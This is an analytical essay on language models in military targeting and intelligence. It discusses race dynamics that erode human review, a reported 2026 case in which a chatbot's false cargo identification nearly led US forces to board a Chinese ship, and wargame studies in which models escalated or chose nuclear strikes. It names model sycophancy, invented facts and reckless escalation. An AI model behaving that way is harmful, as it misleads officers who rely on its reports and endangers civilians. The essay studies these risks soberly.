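Exclusion has the same problem, because an army that bans a tool can lift the ban. But an inspector can check whether a language model has any connection to the targeting system far more easily than whether thousands of users kept their questions within an approved scope. It is harder to decide where targeting begins. A model might translate an intercepted phone call that an analyst later uses to justify a strike, and Khlaaf counts such translation as part of the problem. A ban that broad would cover much ordinary intelligence work, while a narrower one would still let a model's errors into the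 target file.

### The reply from those who want speed

Advocates of rapid adoption can reply to both camps that nobody has tested the effects of restraint either. Some of the intelligence that Votel's analysts never read may have contained warnings. Anyone who proposes a year of testing should estimate the harm that the delay would cause, including the attacks that staff would miss and the civilians whom better information might have saved.

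The present way of working is dangerous. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe air planners who keep target lists in separate Excel and PowerPoint files. If new information moves a site onto the no-strike list while one headquarters still has an old copy, aircraft may bomb it. One shared, current list would reduce that risk, but software can maintain such a list without a language model. So delaying decision-support software in general does harm, but the harm from delaying the part that the two camps want to restrict is less clear.

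Khlaaf and West would not accept average human performance as the standard. They argue that AI fails in ways that are unpredictably different from human failures, and that flattering comparisons with human drivers have been used to excuse the poor reliability of driverless cars. This is a sound objection to a single average, but a commander still has to choose between a tired staff with a model and a tired staff without one, so some comparison is unavoidable. Evaluators could give both teams the same closed cases and record the kinds of mistakes as well as the number. The argument that delay leads to deaths supports testing quickly and paying for enough evaluators, which is close to what Kane and Chaudhry want.

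Advocates can also warn that a ban on one class of model would push staff towards something worse. They might go back to spreadsheets or paste a report into a public chatbot. Craig Martell, then head of the Pentagon's AI office, cautioned that typing something into a publicly accessible tool amounts to releasing it publicly. Older targeting software isn't safe either. Khlaaf and colleagues blame Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems for helping to cause many civilian deaths in Gaza, and acknowledge that neither is a general-purpose model of the kind they want to exclude.

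Whether staff would react this way is a guess. Khlaaf and colleagues also see narrow models built for one military purpose as a better alternative to the chatbot than a spreadsheet, because they can be more effective at that task. But it is hard to build a narrow tool for reading thousands of reports on every subject and in every style, which is the task where a language model is most useful. Planners would lose the least from a ban on using language models to rank targets, because they already have other software for matching weapons to targets and a model's ranking is especially hard to check.

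## Whether competition pushes militaries to give AI more of the decision

In peacetime, a headquarters gives up little by barring a language model from ranking targets. The limit seems a bigger disadvantage once its officers believe that an enemy staff works without one. If both sides think this way, the result may be a race dynamic, in which each side reduces checks or hands more of the decision to software because it expects the other to do the same.

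### How checking becomes the slow part

Suppose a staff takes 50 minutes to collect information and draft a strike, then 10 minutes to check it. If software cuts the collecting and drafting to 1 minute, the officers' check still takes 10 minutes, but it now takes up 10 of the 11 minutes instead of a sixth of the hour.

Intelligence officers then report that the rival can find a rocket launcher and hit it within 8 minutes. Drafting already takes only a minute, so speeding it up further would save too little time to help. The commander could assign more people to the check, accept that the rival will sometimes fire first, or shorten the check. Using one reviewer instead of two, or having an officer approve targets in batches, would shorten it with no immediate drawback. The rival notices that strikes are arriving sooner, concludes that the other side has delegated more to machines, and shortens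 its own checks.

A military can see how fast its rival strikes but not how carefully the rival reviews targets. A rival that got faster by buying better radios can look like one that stopped reviewing targets, so the pressure to give AI more of the decision can start from a misunderstanding. That pressure also arises only for targets where minutes matter, which excludes most buildings.

Competition could push militaries to leave decisions to machines even if none of them wants to. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors left decisions to machines that made them faster, "even if they're bad". Paul Scharre quotes the remark in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Scharre led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons and now works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington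 research organisation. He compares the danger to high-speed trading, where algorithms that act in milliseconds have contributed to sudden price collapses. Financial regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too fast, but armies at war have no regulator to impose a similar safeguard.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis described a more general version of this trap, the security dilemma, in 1978. The steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Those states respond, and the first state may end up no better off.

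Another political scientist, Charles Glaser, pointed out that making a rival less secure isn't always a mistake, since it may deter an attack. The trouble comes from how the rival responds. Scharre gives the example of poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly because it feared French work on gas. Both sides suffered more, and neither gained much military advantage.

Command software makes the dilemma harder to manage because rivals can't easily measure how it is used. A government can count another country's ships and aircraft, but not the minutes a foreign officer spends on a target file, and it may assume the officer spends very few.

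### A mathematical model of racing

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how a race can reduce safety even when every participant wants to avoid a disaster. Their model was about teams competing to build the first extremely powerful AI, though they thought it could apply to other contests where finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and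 at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The three researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/*n*. The two balance when

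*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more hostility reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because when skill mostly decides the race, a team gains less by skipping precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give no risk if neither knows either team's capability, a risk of one in three if each knows only its own, and five in twelve, or about 42 per cent, if both know both. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When both capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead over the runner-up allows, so the danger is greater when the race is close. When enmity and μ are both low, however, public information can be safer than private information.

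On this reasoning, accurate intelligence about a close military rival could make matters worse. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The results are compatible. In a single contest, knowing that a rival is close can tempt a team to gamble. Two sides that hold back over a longer period probably need some way to see that the other is still holding back. The 2013 result is therefore not a case for military secrecy.

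The model fits targeting poorly in other ways. It has one winner, and only the winner's precautions matter, whereas in a war both sides use their systems and both make errors. It also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, but a mistaken strike mostly hurts the people it hits.

That last difference affects what could restrain a military. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which is also about the race to build very powerful AI, argues that a catastrophe shared by both sides drops out of each side's calculation, so even an enormous one does not deter racing. A side has more reason to slow down if it alone suffers the harm from its haste. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety risk a setback that affects only them, and the risk rises the more often they do so.

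### A game with two militaries

A simple game illustrates how much depends on the harm a military suffers from its own AI errors. Two militaries each choose whether to verify AI output properly or to go fast. The table gives one side's scores, and the other side faces the same choice. The scores are invented, and higher is better. In the table, *k* is the harm a fast side suffers from its own errors.

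| | Rival verifies | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | 3 | 1 |
| Go fast | 4 − *k* | 2 − *k* |

If errors carry no penalty, *k* is 0. When its rival verifies, a side gets 4 by going fast and 3 by verifying. When its rival goes fast, it gets 2 by going fast and 1 by verifying. Going fast is better either way, so both sides do it and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both verified.

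If *k* is above 1, verifying is instead the better choice whatever the rival does. With *k* at 1.5, verifying gives 3 rather than 2.5 against a rival that verifies, and 1 rather than 0.5 against a rival that goes fast. Each side therefore verifies out of self-interest, without needing a treaty or trust in the other.

When *k* is between 0 and 1, errors do harm but don't change either side's choice. At 0.5, for example, both sides still go fast and each ends with 1.5. A military in this position could see its mistakes clearly and still conclude, correctly by its own accounting, that it should not slow down.

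Commanders act on the value of *k* they estimate from recorded errors. Suppose the true value is 1.5 but staff record only a third of their errors. Commanders on both sides will see 0.5, go fast, and end with a payoff of 0.5 each, when verifying would have given them 3 each. If staff record no errors, *k* will appear to be zero. Detection also matters in the race model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), where developers who skip precautions lose their whole benefit if someone finds out. The threat of that loss deters them less when detection is less likely.

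This is why it matters that Hegseth's January strategy did not require an error rate. The House Armed Services Committee has approved a defence policy bill with one partial remedy, a programme to identify, track and analyse AI incidents across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The bill would also set up a framework for deploying new models faster. In late November the two chambers were still negotiating a final version.

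How much an error matters to a military depends on whom it harms, so counting errors is not enough. A military suffers directly when it wastes a missile, hits its own troops or gives away a position. When it kills a family in the wrong house, that harm becomes part of *k* only if somebody penalises the military for it, whether a court, a legislature, an ally that withholds intelligence or a superior who ends a career. A general may also count the harm as a matter of conscience, but the pressure to keep up with the enemy will weigh against that.

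In the game, speed is assumed to bring a large advantage. Suppose instead that errors carry no penalty but going fast against a careful rival scores only 2.5, because most targets don't move or the guns run out of shells. Each side now does best by doing what it expects its rival to do, since verifying scores 3 against a rival that verifies, while going fast is still the better choice against one that goes fast. Both sides verifying and both going fast are therefore stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects. Officials who announce that rivals have abandoned human oversight may thus help cause the race they describe, even if they are wrong.

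### "Arms race" or "adoption competition"

Scharre rejects the term "arms race" for military AI. He uses a definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, who reserved the term for two or more comparable rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast because of their competition. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes 20 to 25. Bloomberg Government found about $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, or 0.7 per cent of the total. Scharre said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025 that a later Bloomberg estimate was about 1 per cent. He argued that spending at this level did not make AI a priority, let alone amount to an arms race.

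He thinks militaries compete in adopting AI instead. The leading American and Chinese laboratories may be six to twelve months apart, but he puts the US military five to ten years behind the frontier in using AI, so a laboratory's lead matters little. The advantage goes to the force that works out how to use the technology, as happened with tanks and aircraft.

His estimate of the delay looks too long for language models, since US forces used Claude against Iran about sixteen months after Palantir announced its partnership with Anthropic. His larger point still holds, and Kane and Chaudhry make it too.

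In April 2026 the Pentagon also asked for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had received $225.9 million that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The whole defence request was 42 per cent larger than the current budget. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* gives $53.6 billion for drones and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, out of about $1.45 trillion. Together those items would be just under 7 per cent of the total, and the infrastructure alone a little over 3 per cent.

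Neither share is comparable with Scharre's 1 per cent. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the drone money covers all unmanned efforts, including training and maintenance, so much of it would buy things other than AI. Congress has not agreed to spend it. House appropriators offered the group $1 billion, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*, and the Senate committee's bill adds $3 billion. Most of the rest depended on a separate $350 billion package. By late November that package had little chance of passing, with Democrats due to take control of both chambers in January, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

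So Scharre is probably still right that this is not an arms race in Wallace's sense, though a request of that size makes the claim less certain than it was in 2025. But spending is a poor measure of how much of the decision militaries give to AI. A commander can drop the second reviewer without buying anything. Access to a language model costs very little compared with a fighter aircraft, yet it can change who effectively chooses a target.

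Scharre also fears an "arms race in speed", in which each side automates to keep up with the other, and a "race to the bottom", in which militaries field systems before they have finished testing them. He acknowledges that armed forces also have strong reasons to want reliable equipment and control over their own weapons. But they tolerate accidents that a civilian employer would not. From 2006 to 2020, accidents caused nearly 32 per cent of deaths among US service members.

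His main example of a skipped test is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under schedule pressure, its developers carried out 33 of the 103 tests they had planned for a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. The case shows that a military will cut tests on a system that can kill its own troops, but not that rivalry was the reason, since the programme's manager blamed the rush on a funding deadline.

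Slow procurement doesn't prevent rushed testing either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from concept to operational use, yet the Pentagon began producing it before the first test flight. Language models could likewise be delayed for months by contracts and security approvals, then tested in a hurry.

### What other militaries have and what they plan

Evidence about China comes mainly from research papers and purchasing notices. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Reuters, November 2024) reported that a team including researchers from the People's Liberation Army's (PLA) leading research academy had adapted an American open model into ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool. *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (Reuters, October 2025) described a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also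 cited researchers at Xi'an Technological University, who said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds.

The tenders show that parts of the PLA want language models, and the papers show that researchers are building prototypes. Neither shows that a Chinese headquarters uses a language model to choose targets or has removed an officer from the decision.

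Some Chinese specialists see the same danger as Scharre. He cites Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College when discussing a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for people to make the decisions. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), Gregory Allen reported that Chinese officials had told him they feared AI would make misperception and accidental escalation more likely. Security experts from China and the United States have called for guardrails on military AI, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. These statements count against the assumption that China sees no drawback to giving up human control, though they don't show what the PLA will do.

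Russia's best-documented military AI systems are drones. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets using AI on an American-made computer module. The claim comes from Russia's enemy, but the agency had access to the wreckage. It concerns image recognition on a weapon, and there is much less evidence that Russian command posts use language models.

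Israel has used AI in targeting more extensively than most countries. Besides Gospel and Lavender, its forces have used commercial AI services to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, according to the Associated Press report *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war* (2025). The Guardian reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, an Israeli surveillance agency, had been training its own language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations, and that it was unclear whether the model had been used.

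A simple race between militaries does not easily explain why Israel gave AI more of the targeting decision in Gaza, because its opponents there had no comparable software. Israeli officers had a war to fight, a huge store of intercepted material and commanders who wanted more targets, and those pressures were enough without a rival's system to match.

In March 2025, NATO completed its purchase of Maven for its operational headquarters, about six months after setting out what it needed. The platform is fielded, and NATO's announcement lists language models among its functions, but not which tasks staff give them. Britain's "digital targeting web", meant to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across its forces, was still a plan when the government set a 2027 target for it in the 2025 Strategic Defence Review. Ministers justified the project with lessons from Ukraine.

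### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The largest new American organisation in this field is also still a plan. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which would be responsible for drones, AI and command-and-control systems. It would be the twelfth combatant command, the top level of organisation for running military operations, and would have some of a separate service's powers over people, money and purchasing. A memo set a target date of 1 October 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*, but Congress must approve the command first. Until then the Pentagon will run Project Agincourt, which pairs military operators with entrepreneurs to adapt equipment quickly.

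A smaller body with almost the same name does exist. Air University's *Southcom Establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that in April General Francis Donovan ordered the creation of an Autonomous Warfare Command within Southern Command, which covers Central and South America and the Caribbean. US forces there face no rival as powerful as China.

Hegseth gave mixed reasons for the larger command. He said the pace of war was changing faster than the process that supports it, and pointed to cheap computing and commercial manufacturing. Much of the evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, where drones have caused about 70 per cent of Russian casualties by one estimate. Rivalry is more evident in July's decision to create a single office for unmanned systems, which Breaking Defense (2026) described as part of an effort to keep pace with adversaries' drone programmes.

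Domestic politics also played a part. Senators proposed a command for robotic warfare in June, more than three months before Hegseth's speech (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). The Senate Armed Services Committee said it would "encourage the Department to adopt the future of warfare", in a summary quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. This sounds as much like a legislature pushing a slow department as a response to any particular Chinese programme.

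Budgets and office politics decided how fast an earlier project moved, even though its stated purpose was to counter China. The Pentagon launched Replicator in 2023 to field large numbers of cheap drones. By 2025 it was struggling with congressional criticism, unreliable funding and the lack of a permanent home, and the Pentagon folded it into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group late that year, according to Defense One (2026).

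These bodies devote most of their money and attention to drones, and none exists to put language models in charge of targeting. They could still influence targeting, because a force with thousands more drones will produce more video, possible targets and decisions than its present staff can check.

### What would show that rivalry was the cause

Officials cite adversaries to justify nearly every defence programme, so doing so proves little about whether competition drives a particular one. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also cites low ammunition stocks, limited factory capacity and slow purchasing. Companies that sell AI to militaries have a commercial reason to talk about a race. A headquarters short of analysts might buy a language model even if it had no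 rival.

The best evidence would be an internal document that cites a rival's speed as a reason to drop a particular check, which would be far stronger than a speech about staying ahead of China. For example, a staff paper might estimate that Chinese forces can strike within six minutes of detecting a launcher, and recommend ending a second review because the review takes seven. Minutes showing that officers objected and were overruled because of that estimate would be even stronger evidence.

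When documents stay secret, the timing of a change in approval rules can help explain it. Rivalry becomes a more likely cause if the change comes soon after new intelligence about a rival and before any new contract or budget. If the change comes soon after a supplier delivers a product or a minister sets a deadline for using it, the supplier or the deadline is the better explanation.

Researchers could also compare how much militaries shorten their checks for different tasks. Pressure from a fast enemy should shorten checks most for incoming missiles and mobile launchers, and least for buildings that analysts have watched for years. Missile defence fits this pattern, as militaries have had automatic modes for it since at least the 1980s. If a military shortens its checks on fixed targets just as much, the enemy's speed can't be the main reason, and a shortage of staff or a demand for more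 targets is more plausible.

The same comparison can be made across opponents. A military that delegates as much to AI against an insurgent group as against a major power is probably not responding to its opponent's automation, although it might be preparing to fight a stronger one. If rivalry is the cause, militaries would be expected to restore checks when the rival visibly slows down, but no government has yet had occasion to show this.

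All of these tests need records from before and after a military adopted a language model, showing who approved each target, how long they took to decide and how often they refused. Without these records, an outsider can establish that the military bought the model, but not that the model took over any part of the decision.

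## What errors language models make in military work

When a military staff gives part of its work to a language model, even rare model errors will turn up often because the volume is so high. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), which draws on Katrina Manson's reporting, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. The article lists four weaknesses that the US military knows about but has not sufficiently fixed: hallucination, bias, a tendency to escalate, and sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear).

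### Which errors a reader can notice

Suppose an analyst asks a model about a ship, and the available intelligence consists of a cargo manifest and a few intercepted calls.

The model might invent a fact, for example that the ship took on an extra container at night. A reader who has only the summary probably can't catch this unless the detail is implausible, but anyone who checks the sources can see that nothing in them matches the claim.

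A wrong inference from true facts is harder to catch than an invented fact. Suppose the manifest does list vacuum pumps and high-strength aluminium tubes. Ordinary factories use both, and so do plants that enrich uranium. If a model labels the cargo as nuclear equipment, it has invented nothing and its links all lead to real documents, so only a reader who knows what else the parts are for is likely to object. People make this mistake too. In 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges, although specialists at the Department of Energy disagreed. Investigators later concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

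The wording of a question can push a model towards the wrong inference. If an analyst asks whether a cargo could belong to a weapons programme, the question suggests a yes, and a sycophantic model will give reasons for that answer. Training can have the same effect. *Artificial Eyes*, a study of Chinese military intelligence by the security company Recorded Future, suggests that Chinese analysts might use models built to conform to Communist Party ideology or trained on biased analysis. An officer who shared the bias would not notice it in the model's answers.

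A summary can also lose the uncertainty in its sources. Intelligence analysts express doubt in set phrases, and in American practice "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. Suppose the ship is 70 per cent likely to be carrying a certain kind of pump, and a pump of that kind is 70 per cent likely to be for weapons work. The chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. If the summary reads "the ship is carrying pumps for a weapons programme", it states as fact a claim that is slightly more likely to be false than true. The reader cannot tell from the summary that a "probably" is missing, because the sentence reads normally without it.

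Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured a similar effect in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts. In a direct comparison with summaries written by people, the odds of a sweeping generalisation were almost five times as high in the models' summaries. The study covered only scientific texts, but intelligence reports also depend on their qualifications.

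Another kind of error is giving different answers to the same question. This can happen because most systems choose each fragment of text partly at random from the likely candidates. Users cannot detect the problem from a single answer, but asking again takes little effort.

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) tested whether five models gave consistent advice on a military crisis when they answered in their own words instead of choosing from a menu. All five gave advice that differed in substance between attempts. For most of the models, rewording the question without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than the randomness in how the model selects words. Consistent answers are only weak evidence of accuracy, because a model may misread a manifest the same way every time.

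Poor judgement about escalation is easier to see, at least partly, because it can appear in the recommendation itself. An officer who reads a proposal to board a foreign ship knows that it is drastic. It is harder to notice that the model left out a milder option or wrongly predicted how the other government would respond, and the officer cannot settle the second point by checking the documents in the file.

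### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to CNN's sources, the claim was false and came from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

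Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays an account of an analyst at Special Operations Command who asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI format the result as a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

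Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely at the intelligence. They found that a chatbot had produced the identification and that it was wrong, so they stopped the operation.

The analyst had the first chance to catch the error by comparing the chatbot's answer with the manifest and the intercepts, but either did not do so or did not find the problem that way. The second use of AI changed only the layout, so it did not check the conclusion. It probably made matters worse, because officers may be wary of text they know came from a chatbot, and Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

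The accounts do not mention an editor or supervisor reviewing the report before it went out. If anyone did, they also missed the error. Commanders then treated the report as accurate and began their preparations, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

The final check worked, but the accounts do not explain what prompted it. If officials always re-examine the underlying intelligence before a boarding, the procedure worked as intended, though very late. If one person happened to be suspicious, a similar report could get through next time. Officials also had time to look again while aircraft were launched and a boarding team was assembled. They would have much less time before a strike on a rocket launcher that was about to move.

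### How far to trust the account

The story rests on four unnamed sources. Many outlets repeated it, but they all relied on CNN, so their reports do not corroborate it. Ynetnews attributes the boarding preparations to all four sources, while Schuler and Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* attribute them to two. Only The Maritime Executive reports that the ship continued its voyage.

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. Central Command did not immediately respond to AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

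One source called the report "entirely false", but CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot verify the source's claim.

Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* points out that it is also unclear which chatbot the analyst used, or whether it was a commercial or government product. If it really drew on intercepts in government databases, a tool on a classified network seems more likely than a public website, but that is a guess. The difference may be small: Hindustan Times quotes a former senior official who told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". Since nobody has named the model, the case can't show whether a newer one would have avoided the mistake.

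Several outlets called the error a hallucination, which suggests that the chatbot made something up, but the public details fit a wrong inference equally well. The chatbot may have added an item that was not on the manifest, or it may have assumed the most alarming use of a real item that has several. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because a rule that every sentence must link to its source would expose an invented item within minutes but might do nothing about a wrong inference from a real one.

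One of CNN's sources said this was not an isolated case, according to Ynetnews. US officials also told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under inconsistent instructions, with no common rules for how staff must verify AI-generated information before an operation relies on it. This inconsistency is more worrying than the analyst's mistake, because a careful unit cannot tell whether another unit's report went through the same checks as its own.

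Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked Hegseth and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to the case. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that they also want inspectors to examine the Minab strike and whether the agencies have kept other failures from the public. The senators cite press reports, so their letter is not independent evidence that CNN was right. But inspectors could settle most of the open questions with the analyst's query, the chatbot's answer and the manifest.

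A near miss like this is also easy to leave out of error statistics. Nobody boarded the ship or fired at it, so a military that counted only mistaken strikes or completed operations would record no error, even though aircraft had taken off because of a false report.

### Models in simulated crises

If the boarding had gone ahead, Beijing would have responded, and American staff would have had to propose next steps. A language model could draft those options too. Researchers have tested how models handle such decisions by having them play governments in fictional crises.

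Much of the later debate refers to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each of the study's games, eight copies of the same model each controlled a fictional nation. The nations had different goals and histories, loosely based on real countries, and some wanted to change the world order while others wanted to preserve it. A game lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. Each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade negotiations to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes.

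Before choosing its actions, the model had to write out its private reasoning in under 250 words. A separate model then described the consequences, and the next turn began. Some games started in peace, others after an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers sorted the actions by severity and calculated an escalation score for each game.

Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. They report GPT-4-Base separately because they do not consider it representative of the models that companies release. All five models escalated in some form, in patterns that were hard to predict, and most did so even when the game began in peace. The nations tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

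Those models are from 2023, so the scores are out of date. The study also had no human players, so it cannot show that models escalate more than people would in the same position.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with human experts. They recruited 214 national security experts to play in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation simulate the same teams. The models' overall responses were broadly similar to the experts', but the individual actions differed significantly. These differences depended on which model the researchers used and how they instructed it.

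The models were poor at imitating different kinds of people. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the decisions. When the researchers had a model write out a discussion among the players, the conversation was shallow and the players seemed to get along too well. A military staff that asks a model to argue the enemy's side or challenge a plan may therefore get polite agreement instead.

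The tendency to escalate can be reduced. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reused an earlier study's wargame design with two simple changes that required no technical work on the models. Escalation fell substantially throughout the game. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature, since government staff already use them and can learn to manage the problem.

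This result is good evidence that these models' tendency to escalate can be changed. But if a few changes to the set-up can make a model escalate less, a hurried officer's instructions could make it escalate more. A low escalation score also doesn't show that a model gives good advice, because a model that always recommended waiting would score very well but be useless to a commander whose troops were under attack.

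Newer work by Kenneth Payne of King's College London shows this difficulty clearly. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini play opposing leaders of nuclear powers in several scenarios, choosing their moves from a numbered ladder of escalation. Payne found that the taboo against nuclear weapons did little to restrain the models, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever chose to give in or withdraw, even under severe pressure, and at most they reduced the level of violence.

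The same model could behave very differently from one match to another, so a single match is not enough to label it "aggressive" or "cautious". In a First Strike Fear match against Gemini, Claude recognized on turn 4 that both sides were caught in a spiral and chose to de-escalate. In a Power Transition match against another copy of itself, it chose an expanded nuclear campaign on turn 5.

Payne interprets many matches using Cold War strategist Herman Kahn's idea of escalation dominance, the ability to make an opponent back down by credibly threatening to go one level higher. GPT-5.2 often held back in open-ended scenarios, even when it was losing, and its opponents learned that they could escalate without being punished. Payne describes this as a self-reinforcing losing pattern.

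Whether it was also bad judgement depends on what a government values. A government might accept a loss of influence to avoid a nuclear exchange, but in a game that ends in victory or defeat, that choice counts as failure. The studies therefore disagree on what a good answer is. Elbaum and Panter treat less escalation as an improvement, while in Payne's results restraint invited more pressure.

### What a game can show about a staff tool

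In the studies by Payne and by Rivera and colleagues, the models acted as governments and nobody could overrule them. A military staff is more likely to use a model to draft options for an officer, who then decides. Rivera and colleagues also consider advice the more likely use, but they warn that people may carry out a model's proposals with little thought. The rate of reckless decisions in a headquarters would depend on both the model's proposals and what officers do with them, but these studies measure only the proposals.

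The setting is artificial in other ways. Rivera and colleagues did not tell their models that the crisis was a simulation, but nations named after colours hardly resemble real diplomacy. Models learn from text that includes thrillers and books on nuclear strategy, so a dramatic scenario may lead them to produce the kind of ending such books usually have. The menu of actions is also fixed, and if nuclear attack is one of 27 options, a model that makes an occasional odd choice will eventually pick it.

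Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that the details of their instructions probably affected what they found, and they advise against treating the results as strong evidence of how such systems would act in general. But they expect real users to give models goals and historical context in much the same way.

Simulations are most useful for finding out whether a behaviour is possible and what triggers it. Claude de-escalated in one scenario and launched a nuclear campaign in another, which gives evaluators good reason to test a staff tool across many scenarios. But they could not use either result to estimate how often the tool would give reckless advice during a dispute over a ship.

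A test closer to the work a staff tool actually does would use files from past crises. Staff officers and a model would each propose options from the same documents. Experts would then mark the reckless proposals and note any sensible ones that were missing, without knowing which list came from the model. The test would still be easier than a real crisis, because someone would already have chosen which documents belong in the file.

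### Why a benchmark average does not carry over

Hallucination benchmarks give clear rates, but for tasks unlike most intelligence work. HalluLens, the 2025 benchmark that Kane and Chaudhry cite, has three main tests. The range of 27 to 85 per cent comes from the first, which uses short questions based on Wikipedia articles. The second requires longer answers, and the third checks whether a model will describe things that do not exist, such as an invented animal or product.

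In the short-question test, the models had to answer from memory. An analyst normally supplies documents or connects the model to a database, so the errors that matter are departures from that material. A model that recalls Wikipedia poorly may still summarise a supplied page accurately, but do badly on 300 reports that contradict one another. The benchmark's rate is therefore not an estimate for either task, and could be too high or too low.

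The way a benchmark counts errors also affects the result. HalluLens calculates its hallucination rate for short questions only from those the model attempted. If a model declines 60 of 100 questions and gets 10 of the remaining 40 wrong, its hallucination rate is 25 per cent, although it gave a wrong answer to only 10 per cent of all the questions. A commander would want to know both figures, and how often the model declined questions it could have answered.

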